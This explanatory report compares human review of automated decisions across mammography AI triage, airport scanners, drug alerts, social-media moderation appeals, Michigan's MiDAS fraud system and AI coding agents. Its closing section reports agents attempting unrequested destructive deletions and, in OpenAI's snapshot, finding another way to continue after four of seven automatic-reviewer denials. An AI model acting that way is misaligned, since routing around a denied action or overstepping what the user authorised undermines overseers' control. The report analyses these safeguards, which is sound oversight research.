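The MASAI trial is the largest randomised test of AI in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 Swedish women, half of whom had standard double reading. For the other half, AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan and helped them find suspicious areas. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of these scans went to a single radiologist and that the AI group needed 44% fewer readings. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* gives the totals as 61,248 readings with AI and 109,692 without.

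Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. The remaining cancers were interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 12% fewer with AI. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial did not establish a reduction. Screening with AI did meet the trial's standard for being no worse, which allowed an increase of up to 20%.

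The higher hit rate comes mostly from finding more cancers at screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Screening with AI therefore found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. If these estimates are right, only about one in seven of the extra cancers would have been diagnosed before the next screening. Some of the others would have grown and been found later, and some might never have caused harm. The paper describes the benefit as genuine because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is reasonable, but only longer follow-up can show how much these women gained.

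MASAI is strong evidence that one radiologist with AI can replace two for most scans. It is much weaker evidence for removing the remaining radiologist, because a person still read every scan. Gommers has said that the results do not support replacing professionals with AI. If nobody had read the 90% of scans that went to a single radiologist, the reading workload would have fallen by about 90% instead of 44%, but the programme would have missed every cancer that radiologists found in those scans.

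The GEMINI researchers modelled a similar arrangement, in which AI replaced the second of two radiologists for some scans. One setting would have saved 44% of the work but missed one of the cancers that routine double reading found. A more cautious setting would have saved 37% and missed none of those cancers.

### Labels and second thoughts in Germany

PRAIM comes closer to automatic clearance because its software labelled individual scans as normal. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed data from 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read every scan, and each could choose for each scan between their usual viewing software and a viewer with AI. The AI ran on every scan. The table shows what the radiologists found in the scans it labelled normal and in the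 rest.

| | Labelled "normal" | Not labelled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scans | 262,055 | 199,763 |
| Women recalled | 3,067 | 16,263 |
| Cancers found | 45 | 2,836 |
| Cancers per 1,000 scans | 0.17 | 14.2 |
| Share of recalls that found cancer | 1.5% | 17.4% |

If nobody had read the labelled scans, radiologists would have read 57% fewer scans, and the programme would have missed 45 (1.6%) of the cancers it found. It would also have avoided recalling 3,022 women without cancer, or 67 for each missed cancer. Automatic clearance can thus reduce false alarms as well as work, because people who look at many harmless items will find some of them suspicious.

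Letting the machine clear the scans it labels normal would reduce reading time by a smaller percentage than the number of scans. Radiologists using the AI viewer spent an average of 39 seconds on a scan labelled normal and 67 seconds on each of the others. Scans labelled normal made up 59% of the scans in this group but only about 46% of the reading time. The label may have made the radiologists read faster.

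The label may also have made them less careful. They found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 scans labelled normal when at least one radiologist used the AI viewer, and 0.23 when neither did. Automation bias could explain the gap, and Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that a "normal" label may reduce recalls through this bias. But the gap is based on only 45 cancers, and some radiologists switched to their usual software when a scan needed a closer look, which would have moved cancers into the group read without the AI viewer. The 45 is also a minimum, because it excludes cancers that everybody missed.

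The AI viewer also had a "safety net". If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the area and prompted the radiologist to look again. This is a human-cleared alarm, but it appears only after the radiologist has formed an opinion, so the radiologist cannot just copy the software's assessment. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist might have caught some. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also correct.

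After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recall rates were about the same. The raw detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, but many radiologists had used the AI viewer for scans labelled normal and their usual software for the rest, which put more of the cancers in the comparison group. This bias clearly existed, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on the adjustment made for it. Staff of Vara, the company that makes the software, co-wrote the study.

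Eisemann and colleagues then recalculated the results as if nobody had read the labelled scans. Detection was still 16.7% higher than without AI (17.6% in the main analysis), and recalls were 15% lower. That calculation assumes that radiologists would judge the remaining scans just as they did before.

### Scans that nobody read

The Spanish AITIC trial tested automatic clearance more directly. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), Elías-Cabot and colleagues put the scans of 31,301 women in Córdoba through two processes in parallel. One was standard double reading. In the other, AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, classed those scoring 7 or less as normal, and sent the rest to two radiologists, who had AI support. OncoDaily's article of the same title gives the detailed counts.

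| | Standard double reading | With automatic clearance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scans that nobody read | 0 | 19,917 |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 4.2% | 4.8% |

The process with automatic clearance needed 64% fewer readings and found 15% more cancers. It also recalled 15% more women, which exceeded the researchers' 5% limit. Based on the published rates, that is about 220 extra recalls for 30 extra cancers, or roughly six more healthy women recalled for each extra cancer found.

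Clearance can only lose cancers, so it cannot explain the extra ones found. The AI process found 54 cancers that standard reading missed, and it missed 24 that standard reading found. Of those 24, the AI had cleared 11, and radiologists missed the other 13 despite AI support. A hospital that used the AI support without letting the AI clear any scans would therefore probably find more cancers than either process in the trial.

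*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), published by the software's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, compares 11 cancers missed with AI to 54 missed without it. This comparison is too favourable to AI because the 11 exclude another 13 that radiologists missed, so the like-for-like figures are 24 and 54. The comparison also counts cancers found through AI support as a benefit of automatic clearance.

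The better argument for clearance is that reading the cleared scans would find few cancers for the work involved. Two radiologists would have to make 39,834 readings of these scans to find those 11 cancers, or about 3,600 readings per cancer, compared with 316 in standard reading. At the German average of 39 seconds per reading, 3,600 readings take about 39 hours. Those 3,600 readings could instead be used to double-read the scans of 1,800 more women, among whom standard reading would find about 11 cancers. Clearing low-risk scans could therefore save more lives than it loses if a shortage of radiologists is keeping women from being screened, but missing the 11 cancers is harder to justify where there are enough radiologists.

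Nine of the 11 cancers were in women who had tomosynthesis, a kind of mammography that builds a 3D image from several X-rays. The share of scans cleared for each technique implies that the software let through about 0.2 known cancers per 1,000 cleared scans with ordinary mammography and 1.0 with tomosynthesis. The rate for ordinary mammography is close to Germany's 0.17. The higher rate for tomosynthesis suggests that software can be much less safe for clearing one type of image than another, although nine cancers are too few to measure the difference precisely. The software may have been worse at reading tomosynthesis, or radiologists may have seen more in those images.

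The true losses could be larger, because the trial could only count cancers that at least one of the two processes found. It also could not measure interval cancers separately for each process, because either one could lead to a woman being recalled. The software's approvals in Europe and the United States do not currently cover automatic clearance. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the researchers want further studies of the legal and safety implications of automatic clearance.

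### How the remaining scans affect reviewers

In Córdoba, at least one process found cancer in one woman in 124. Among the scans left after clearance, the rate was one in 47. The German model predicted 15% fewer recalls on the assumption that such an increase would not affect radiologists' judgment, but recalls rose by 15% in the Spanish trial.

Recalls rose for ordinary mammography but not for the other kind of image. Radiologists may be more willing to recall a woman when they know her scan has already failed one test, but if that were the main reason, recalls should have risen for both kinds. The AI support may have drawn attention to more harmless spots on the ordinary mammograms, or its threshold may have been lower for them. The trial changed the mix of scans and added AI support at the same time, so it cannot separate these explanations. A programme should measure its recall rate after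 introducing clearance rather than rely on a calculation from old readings.

Pooled results also do not show what happens when nobody reads the low-risk scans. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis of more than a million examinations, found that triage designs cut initial readings by 44–70% and recalls by an average of 11%. Across all the designs it covered, detection was about the same as with standard double reading. However, its triage group includes MASAI, where a radiologist read every scan.

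### Noticing when the machine gets worse

A machine's error rates can change when it moves to a new hospital or scanner. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's software on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, followed by a trial run at 12 sites in which the software did not affect care. The scans in the trial run differed enough from the past ones that the researchers had to reset the software's threshold.

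With automatic clearance, a shift like this could cause the machine to clear more women with cancer without anybody noticing. A sudden change in the share of scans cleared would be a useful warning, but it would not show how many cancers the machine was missing. Some would be diagnosed as interval cancers, up to two years later. A hospital could have radiologists read a random sample of cleared scans, but at the rate in the Spanish trial, they would need to read about 18,000 to find ten cancers. A small audit can therefore catch a gross failure but cannot show that the miss rate has stayed the same.

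### From checked bags to cabin bags

Airports have long used automatic clearance for checked baggage, where screeners see only the bags that raised an explosives alarm. The National Research Council's *Engineering Aviation Security Environments* (2013) explains that a 2001 law required explosives detection systems to scan every checked bag on US flights. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs the screening, prioritized high detection, which produced many false alarms for staff to resolve. A low alarm threshold makes sense here because screeners recheck only the bags that raise an alarm, so a miss goes unchecked.

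Cabin bags were harder to clear this way because officers also have to find guns and knives, which explosives detectors do not detect. The new detectors for these items allow alarm-only viewing, in which the officer sees an image only if any detector flags it. If a lane handles 170 bags an hour and 10% raise an alarm, the officer has 17 images an hour to judge instead of 170, and could cover several lanes.

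The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC, 2026) lists two certified detectors of this kind, both for computed tomography scanners. One is SeeTrue's software, certified in January 2026. The other is the Smiths Detection system mentioned earlier, whose approval covers alarm-only lanes. Passenger Terminal Today reports that the Netherlands and Germany had already approved it nationally.

Canada is at an earlier stage. *Beyond the Checkpoint* (2026), a newsletter from the country's airport screening authority, CATSA, reports preliminary tests of alarm-only viewing at its test facility. CATSA is working with the transport ministry to start an airport trial. It has also been collecting data from a prohibited-items detector at Toronto Pearson since December 2025, and in June 2026 it was still reviewing the detection and false-alarm rates.

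European certification means that a detector met the requirements of Standard 1. ECAC's public list specifies the scanner, software version and tray models, but gives no hit rates or false-alarm rates. Without these rates, outsiders cannot estimate how many guns and knives an alarm-only lane would let through.

The Swiss experiments on explosives detectors suggest that the loss could vary widely. In the 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, alarm-only viewing would have cut the share of bombs caught from at least 90% to at most 75%. In the 2022 experiment with packed bags, it would have cut the share only from 39% to about 35%, because screeners rarely found the bombs that the detector missed. The certified systems use 3D images and may do much better, but alarm-only viewing would still miss whatever screeners would have found in the cleared images.

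An eye-tracking experiment that CASRA was still analysing in June 2025 could help to measure that loss for guns and knives. It examines how a detector for these items changes the way screeners search an image, including how long they look at threats. Huegli and colleagues cite earlier eye-tracking research in which people mainly inspected the marked areas. If screeners with a detector barely look at a knife it has failed to mark, showing them every image offers little protection, and the loss from showing them only images with alarms would be smaller than it seems. The loss would be considerable if they still find most unmarked knives.

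Airports also have two problems that breast screening does not. First, smugglers who learn which items the software clears can pack accordingly. Second, a passenger who carries a knife onto an aircraft and never uses it leaves no record of the miss, whereas a missed cancer usually comes to light eventually. To measure the machine's miss rate for each kind of prohibited item, an airport would need to send through enough testers carrying real ones. Projecting fake threats into the images on an officer's screen would not reveal the machine's misses, because it tests the officer.

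## What an override costs and who pays

An airport officer can cancel a needless search by pressing a button, but overriding a machine's decision can take much more effort elsewhere. A doctor may have to certify that a patient really needs a drug, and a person flagged for fraud by a government computer may have to find a lawyer. Designers choose much of this effort. Making overrides easier lets people correct more wrong decisions but also leads them to reverse more right ones. The person who has to make the effort is often not the person harmed by the mistake.

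### Drug alerts that doctors can dismiss

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, unusual doses and drugs that interact badly. Doctors can usually dismiss a warning with a few clicks and prescribe the drug anyway. Medical researchers call this an override, but it is closer to dismissing a human-cleared alarm, because the doctor makes the decision.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined two Saudi hospitals where software gave 4.4 million alerts for 5.1 million prescribed drugs. Inpatient prescriptions set off more than three alerts per drug. Doctors dismissed 95% of all alerts. If each dismissal took five seconds, they spent about 5,900 hours on them.

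As with bedside monitors, many of the alerts should be dismissed. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, researchers checked the medical records behind 382 alerts about emergency patients in Korea and found that only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. They chose drugs because doctors often dismissed their alerts, so the share of relevant alerts across all drugs was probably higher.

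*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied 24,849 drug-interaction alerts at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, where many of the unimportant alerts had already been screened out. Doctors and other prescribers dismissed 60% of the alerts. The researchers reviewed a sample of 496 dismissals and judged 68% appropriate. The other 158 put patients at risk of harm, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure (45 cases) or heart damage (26 cases). The sample came from the 62 prescribers who dismissed the most alerts, so other prescribers may have made better decisions.

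On those figures, blocking the orders behind 100 dismissed alerts would have stopped 32 unwise prescriptions and 68 reasonable ones. A block that is hard but possible to override might do better, provided that doctors make the effort mainly when the patient needs the drug.

### A block that takes effort to override

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested such a block in a randomised trial published in 2010. The block covered one pair of drugs, the blood thinner warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together make bleeding more likely. Penn Medicine, the university's medical centre, calls it a "nearly hard stop". The block held back the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

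The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals to the block or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist stepped in. They counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. With the block, 111 of 194 alerts (57%) were successful, compared with 20 of 148 (14%) with the usual practice.

The university board that oversees research on patients at first rejected the study because it thought the block would so obviously work that withholding it from some patients would be unethical. The board later ended the trial after about six months. The block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately, two with the antibiotic and two with warfarin. None of them came to harm.

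At the usual rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders, so the block probably stopped about 85 more. If the four delays were among those, roughly one in 21 of the extra stops was a serious mistake. Whether the other 81 stops outweighed these delays depends on how often the two drugs together cause serious bleeding, which the trial did not measure. If they caused it in one patient in 50, for example, the block would have prevented one or two serious bleeds and delayed four urgent treatments.

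The trial's measure of success also had two weaknesses. A clinician who gave up on a drug the patient needed would count as a success. The ten-minute limit may have missed some of the pharmacists' successes, since a clinician could cancel an order after a later phone call.

In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom recommends using hard stops very sparingly, where there is no alternative. One example is an order of isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, for a pregnant woman. There is almost never a good reason to override that block, so making it difficult to override does little harm. But some patients do need both of the drugs paired in the trial. About 300 patients a year received the combination at the university's hospitals, and Penn Medicine says it may be justified for some patients, such as people with HIV.

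The hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call any doctor who ordered both drugs. This moves some of the effort from the doctor to the pharmacist. The call takes both people's time, but the pharmacist can listen to the doctor's reasons, whereas a form is equally inconvenient whether those reasons are good or bad.

### Better-aimed alerts

Hospitals can also reduce the effort by giving fewer unnecessary alerts. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* reports a pilot trial of alerts for newer blood thinners. The software gave an alert only when an order departed from the drug's label, given the reason for treatment and the patient's kidney function and other drugs. Only one prescriber asked to leave the trial, which ran from August 2022 to April 2023. Of the 243 alerts, 16 (6.6%) were false because of incomplete data.

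The two figures measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable, though this one looks far better than the Korean result. An alert can be correct according to the label and still not help a doctor who has already considered the problem. The pilot mainly showed that prescribers will accept well-targeted alerts.

There is less evidence about whether alerts of any kind make patients safer. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 13 randomised trials and 56 before-and-after studies, and found that most fell short of its quality criteria. Only two of the trials concealed which group the next participant would join, a basic precaution against bias, and only 12 of the before-and-after studies allowed for seasonal changes. A hospital that filters its alerts will save doctors time, but it should also check what happens to the patients whose alerts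 it removed.

### Posts that users have to win back

On social media, an override usually comes after software has removed a post, and the user has to complain to get it back. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give the user a statement of reasons, without which the user has little to argue against. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) explains that the statement must set out the facts behind the decision, whether the platform used automation, and how the user can challenge the decision.

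Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives EU figures for the first half of 2025. The table shows the total and four of the categories, with percentages calculated from Meta's counts.

| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Removed by automation | Complaints per 100 removals | Restored per 100 complaints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 4 | 27 |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 14 | 55 |
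| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 23 | 17 |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 21 | 12 |
| All removals | 23.8 million | 81% | 9 | 35 |

Users complained 2.25 million times, and Facebook restored 786,034 posts. The typical complaint to Facebook or Instagram took under an hour to decide, so a user who complains promptly may lose little. Losing an account is worse, because the user cannot get into the service while the complaint is pending. Instagram users complained 11.9 million times about closed accounts, and Meta restored 4.6 million accounts (*DSA Transparency Report*, 2025).

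High reversal rates are common across platforms. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them.

The EU's public database of statements of reasons is an unreliable record of how many of these decisions machines made. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined 630 million statements that eight platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. Facebook and Instagram marked no decisions as fully automated, although their own reports describe extensive automation. X marked nearly all of its decisions as made without automation, although it made them almost instantly. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated.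 Comparing automated and human decisions in this database would therefore mostly measure differences in how platforms fill in the form.

### Why restorations undercount wrong removals

Facebook restored 3.3% of the posts it removed in the EU after a complaint. The share of removals that were wrong was almost certainly higher, because a mistake shows up in this figure only if the user complains and the platform then agrees. If w is the share of removals that are wrong, q the chance that a wrongly treated user complains, and r the chance that the platform then restores the post,

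share restored = w · q · r.

Meta estimates in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that one or two in ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. If w was between 10% and 20% in the EU too, then q · r was between about 17% and 33%, and at least two thirds of the wrongly removed posts stayed down. This estimate is rough because the December figure excludes large spam attacks, some of the complaints concerned earlier removals, and, as Meta points out, not every restoration corrects an error.

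The 35% success rate for complaints probably overstates the share of removals that were wrong, because people are more likely to complain when they have a good case. Complaint rates also depend on who the users are. Facebook got 4 complaints per 100 removals for spam and 23 for bullying, perhaps because spammers find it easier to open a new account than to argue about the old one.

Meta also publishes an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later reversed. It was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together, but higher for Facebook posts in particular languages, ranging from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The combined rate probably includes many actions with no language attached, such as closing fake accounts, whose owners seldom appeal.

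Users who are still unhappy can go to an independent body, but very few do. Maynard compiled the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. The largest platforms disclosed outcomes for 45.3 million complaints, while users submitted 14,989 disputes to independent bodies. The platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision.

Many of these losses may reflect missing evidence rather than wrong decisions. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions by one of the outside bodies. In 72% of them, the platform did not supply the disputed content, so the centre decided for the user by default. When it could examine the content, it overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions overall and 52% of their decisions to remove a post. The cases were not a random sample, so these rates do not apply to removals in general.

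A default decision may not help the user much. The centre's decisions are not binding, and platforms do not consistently report whether they have carried them out. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but could examine the content in fewer than 150. Decisions took 65 days on average, by which time a post about an election or a concert has lost most of its value.

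Platforms can also penalise people for complaining too much. Maynard counts 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded" complaints in half a year, 1.5 million of them on YouTube. Some limit is reasonable, since anyone can flood a free complaint system. But YouTube also reversed its decision in only 9.6% of complaints, compared with 46.2% for TikTok. Users who expect to lose and risk a penalty may not complain about a real mistake.

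### Meta acts automatically on less

In January 2025, Meta decided to remove fewer posts automatically. Its software would still look for illegal content and severe violations, but Meta would rely more on users' reports for milder ones. It switched off error-prone automated systems while it worked on them, and raised the thresholds of others. In some cases it also required several layers of review before removing a post, which is a form of the both-must-agree rule.

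The table combines Meta's first-quarter report with its later reports on the results: *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The last column gives the prevalence of violent and graphic content, which is its estimated share of all content views.

| Quarter | Mistaken removals | Violent content on Facebook |
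| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2024 | 10–20% of removals (December estimate) | 0.06–0.07% |
| Early 2025 | Down by half in the US | About 0.09% |
| Spring 2025 | Down by more than 75% in the US | Higher, no figure given |
| Summer 2025 | Under 10% of Facebook removals | 0.19–0.20% |
| Late 2025 | Steady, apart from a brief jump after a bug | 0.15–0.16% |
| Spring 2026 | About 9% of Facebook removals | 0.20–0.21% |

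The higher thresholds seem to have led to some extra misses. Meta says its efforts to reduce mistakes contributed to the rise in violent content in early 2025 and caused the rise that spring. The estimated level fell when Meta adjusted its automatic detection late in the year. But the policy change does not explain the whole increase. Meta changed how its reviewers label the samples behind these estimates in summer 2025, and it attributes the 2026 increase to world events.

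The 50% drop in mistakes is also weak evidence of better judgment, because it is a drop in their number. A platform that removes half as many posts will make about half as many mistakes even if its judgment is no better. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million between the last quarter of 2024 and the first of 2025, and that Meta did not explain how it had calculated the 50% figure. The later figures are more useful because they give mistakes as a share of removals. They suggest that the share has fallen since December 2024, but the size of the fall is uncertain because the earlier estimate excluded large spam attacks.

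When fewer posts are taken down by mistake, the people who wrote them have less work to do. Some of that work now falls on people who see abusive posts, because they have to report them before Meta will act. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argues that users' reports are less reliable than automatic enforcement because people judge posts differently and use the reporting tools inconsistently.

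Reporting a post is often not enough to get it removed, either. In the first half of 2025, people in the EU complained 1.9 million times that Facebook had left up a post they had reported. Facebook removed 190,252 posts as a result, about one for every ten complaints. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platforms in 63% of the disputes of this kind that it could examine, though these were again cases that people had chosen to pursue.

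### Michigan's fraud findings

A wrong finding of fraud can take away someone's wages, while a wrongly removed post is usually a nuisance. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a $47 million computer system called MiDAS to handle claims and identify fraud. The state designed it to run without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). In its account of the audit, FOX 17 says MiDAS approved and paid benefits, then reversed the approvals and demanded the money back.

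The penalty was four times the amount of the alleged fraud. Someone the computer flagged for an alleged $1,000 fraud therefore owed $5,000 in all, and the state could collect it from their wages and tax refunds. The main way to override the decision was to appeal.

The agency later reviewed the findings. Staff had some part in a number of them, which allows a comparison.

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
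| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The often-quoted 93% error rate, which appears in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's own counts also changed. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives a total of roughly 50,000 cases, about 28,000 of them with some staff involvement.

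The error rate with staff involvement was about half the rate for the computer alone, but this does not prove that staff caught half of the errors. If staff had received the same mix of cases, 85% of them wrong, and upheld every correct accusation, they would have had to dismiss about 86% of the wrong ones to get the error rate down to 44%. They would also have had to start with some 84,000 accusations to end up with 22,589 findings, which seems far too many. It is more likely that the cases that reached staff were stronger to begin with, or of a different kind. An error rate of 44% is still terrible for accusations of fraud, so some human involvement was plainly not an adequate safeguard.

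Appeals usually succeeded, but they were of little help to anyone who first learned of the accusation when the state took part of their pay. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the auditor also wanted the agency to explain its accusations better.

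The agency stopped deciding fraud cases by computer alone in August 2015, and since then trained staff have had to make the finding. In effect, it replaced an automated decision with a human-cleared alarm. The state agreed to reforms in 2017 but paid a $20 million settlement only in autumn 2022, seven years after the automatic findings ended and nine years after they began. Bridge Michigan reports that the agency later hired Deloitte to replace MiDAS under a $78 million contract.

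The state had also been collecting money from the penalties. A news report in the AI Incident Database, an archive of AI failures, says a fund made up mostly of fraud fines grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million in 2016. Lawmakers then voted to use $10 million of it to balance the state budget. The fund was already growing before MiDAS started, so the system cannot account for all of the growth. But an agency that keeps the penalties has less financial reason to look for its own mistakes than one that has to pay for them.

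### A ledger of override costs

The burdens of an override include the reviewer's time, the delay during the review and the harm to the person the machine stopped. When nobody corrects a mistake, its operators also lose information, so they have no reason to change the machine.

| | Dismissible drug alert | Near-mandatory block | Removed post | Michigan fraud finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
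| Effort | Doctor makes a few clicks | Doctor certifies the need | User complains; platform reviews the complaint | Accused person appeals; agency reviews the case |
| Delay | Seconds | Long enough to matter for four patients | Usually under an hour; 65 days on average at an outside body | Years for many people |
| Harm if a mistake stands | Patient gets a dangerous drug | Patient goes without a needed drug | User loses an audience, contacts or income | Accused person loses wages or tax refunds |
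| Information lost | Why the doctor dismissed the alert | Whether a doctor who gave up was right to order the drug | Mistakes that nobody complains about | Mistakes that nobody appeals in time |

Reviewing automated decisions only after a complaint saves the organisation work but creates work for users. If a moderator needs one minute per post, checking all of Facebook's 19.3 million automated removals in the EU beforehand would have taken 322,000 hours. Reviewing the 2.25 million complaints took about 38,000 hours at the same pace, assuming that people reviewed them all. On these assumptions, the platform saved about 284,000 hours. If each complaint took the user five minutes to write, users spent about 188,000 hours complaining, and some of their posts were never restored.

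A platform has good reason to prefer this arrangement even when it is worse overall. Suppose reviewing a decision beforehand costs the platform 50 cents and prevents an average of $2 of harm to users. The review is worth doing, but the platform saves money by skipping it unless it has to compensate users or expects to lose them. The incentives are less lopsided in prescribing, because a doctor who dismisses an alert has to deal with the consequences for the patient and may be legally liable.

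The loss of information is easy to overlook because it makes the machine seem better than it is. At the Saudi hospitals, doctors gave no reason for 37.7% of alert dismissals, so the hospitals could not tell whether the alert was useless, the doctor was in a hurry, or the patient had already taken the drug safely. Asking for a reason every time would add work, and a busy doctor might choose the first reason on the menu.

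When overturn rates are based on appeals, they can fall even if a system makes as many mistakes as before. Meta says it monitors how often users appeal and how often they win, and may investigate if these numbers look abnormal. Suppose 10% of a system's removals are wrong, 40% of the users affected by these mistakes appeal, and they all win. Reviewers then overturn 4% of all removals. If the platform adds a long appeal form and only 20% of those users appeal, the rate falls to 2%. A manager who relied on that rate would think the system had improved and might let it act on more posts. Meta also audits random samples of decisions, which avoids this problem because the samples include decisions nobody challenged.

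## Approving or interrupting the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by running commands, editing files or using a web browser. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex originally asked the user for permission before most actions that could do damage. Clicking "approve" takes little effort, but a long task can require dozens of clicks. In 2026 both companies added modes in which a second model checks risky actions, and the agent keeps working unless that model or the user stops it.

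### One coding task under three arrangements

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to move an online shop to a new payment library, and the agent takes 1,000 actions of about ten seconds each. Most of them stay inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can edit the project's files and run commands. According to OpenAI's documentation, its Codex agent normally pauses for human approval when it needs to act outside the sandbox, for instance to use the network or edit files elsewhere.

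*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use, in which 720 of 10,000 actions left the sandbox. At that rate, the programmer's task would produce 72 prompts. In this example, one of them is about deleting a database that the agent treats as its own test copy but that other programmers share. The table assumes that the programmer is busy with other work, notices each prompt after two minutes and takes 16 seconds to decide.

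| | Ask before each step outside the sandbox | Run until stopped | Run with an automatic reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | 72 | 0 | 0.3 on average |
| Programmer's time on prompts | 20 minutes | None | A few seconds |
| Time the agent waits | 2 h 43 min | None | Under a minute |
| Time to finish | 5 h 30 min | 2 h 47 min | 2 h 47 min |
| The deletion, if the programmer does nothing | Waits | Goes ahead | Goes ahead unless the reviewer blocks it |

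The prompts almost double the time to finish, mainly because the programmer doesn't notice them right away. If the programmer stayed at the screen, the prompts would add only 20 minutes, but the programmer could do little else. Without prompts, the programmer would have to watch for nearly three hours to have any chance of stopping the deletion, which might take less than a second.

The last column is based on OpenAI's snapshot, in which the automatic reviewer approved 713 of the 720 actions and denied seven. The agent found another way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

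A permission prompt is a human-cleared alarm that holds the agent's action until someone answers. An automatic reviewer clears most of the actions that would otherwise prompt the user, and when it blocks an action, that is an automated decision the user can often override.

### What counts as a real case

The same command can be dangerous or harmless depending on what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of the code. The agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The deletion would have been fine if the user had asked for the remote branches to be deleted.

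A real case is an action that could do serious harm and the user has not authorised. Stopping it before it runs is a hit, and stopping any other action is a false alarm.

The share of prompts that users approve measures neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate. It was 93% in Anthropic's earlier account and 97% in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Such a high share is reasonable if nearly all the prompts are about harmless actions, so it does not show that users are careless. Testing whether they check the prompts requires showing them commands already known to be dangerous.

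### Testing people and a classifier on the same commands

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Anthropic also ran its classifier, the model that replaces the prompts, on the same commands. These counts follow from the published totals:

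| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers' hit rate was 13.6%, and the classifier's was 89%. If either could have stopped a command, the hit rate would have been 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points higher than with the classifier alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed.

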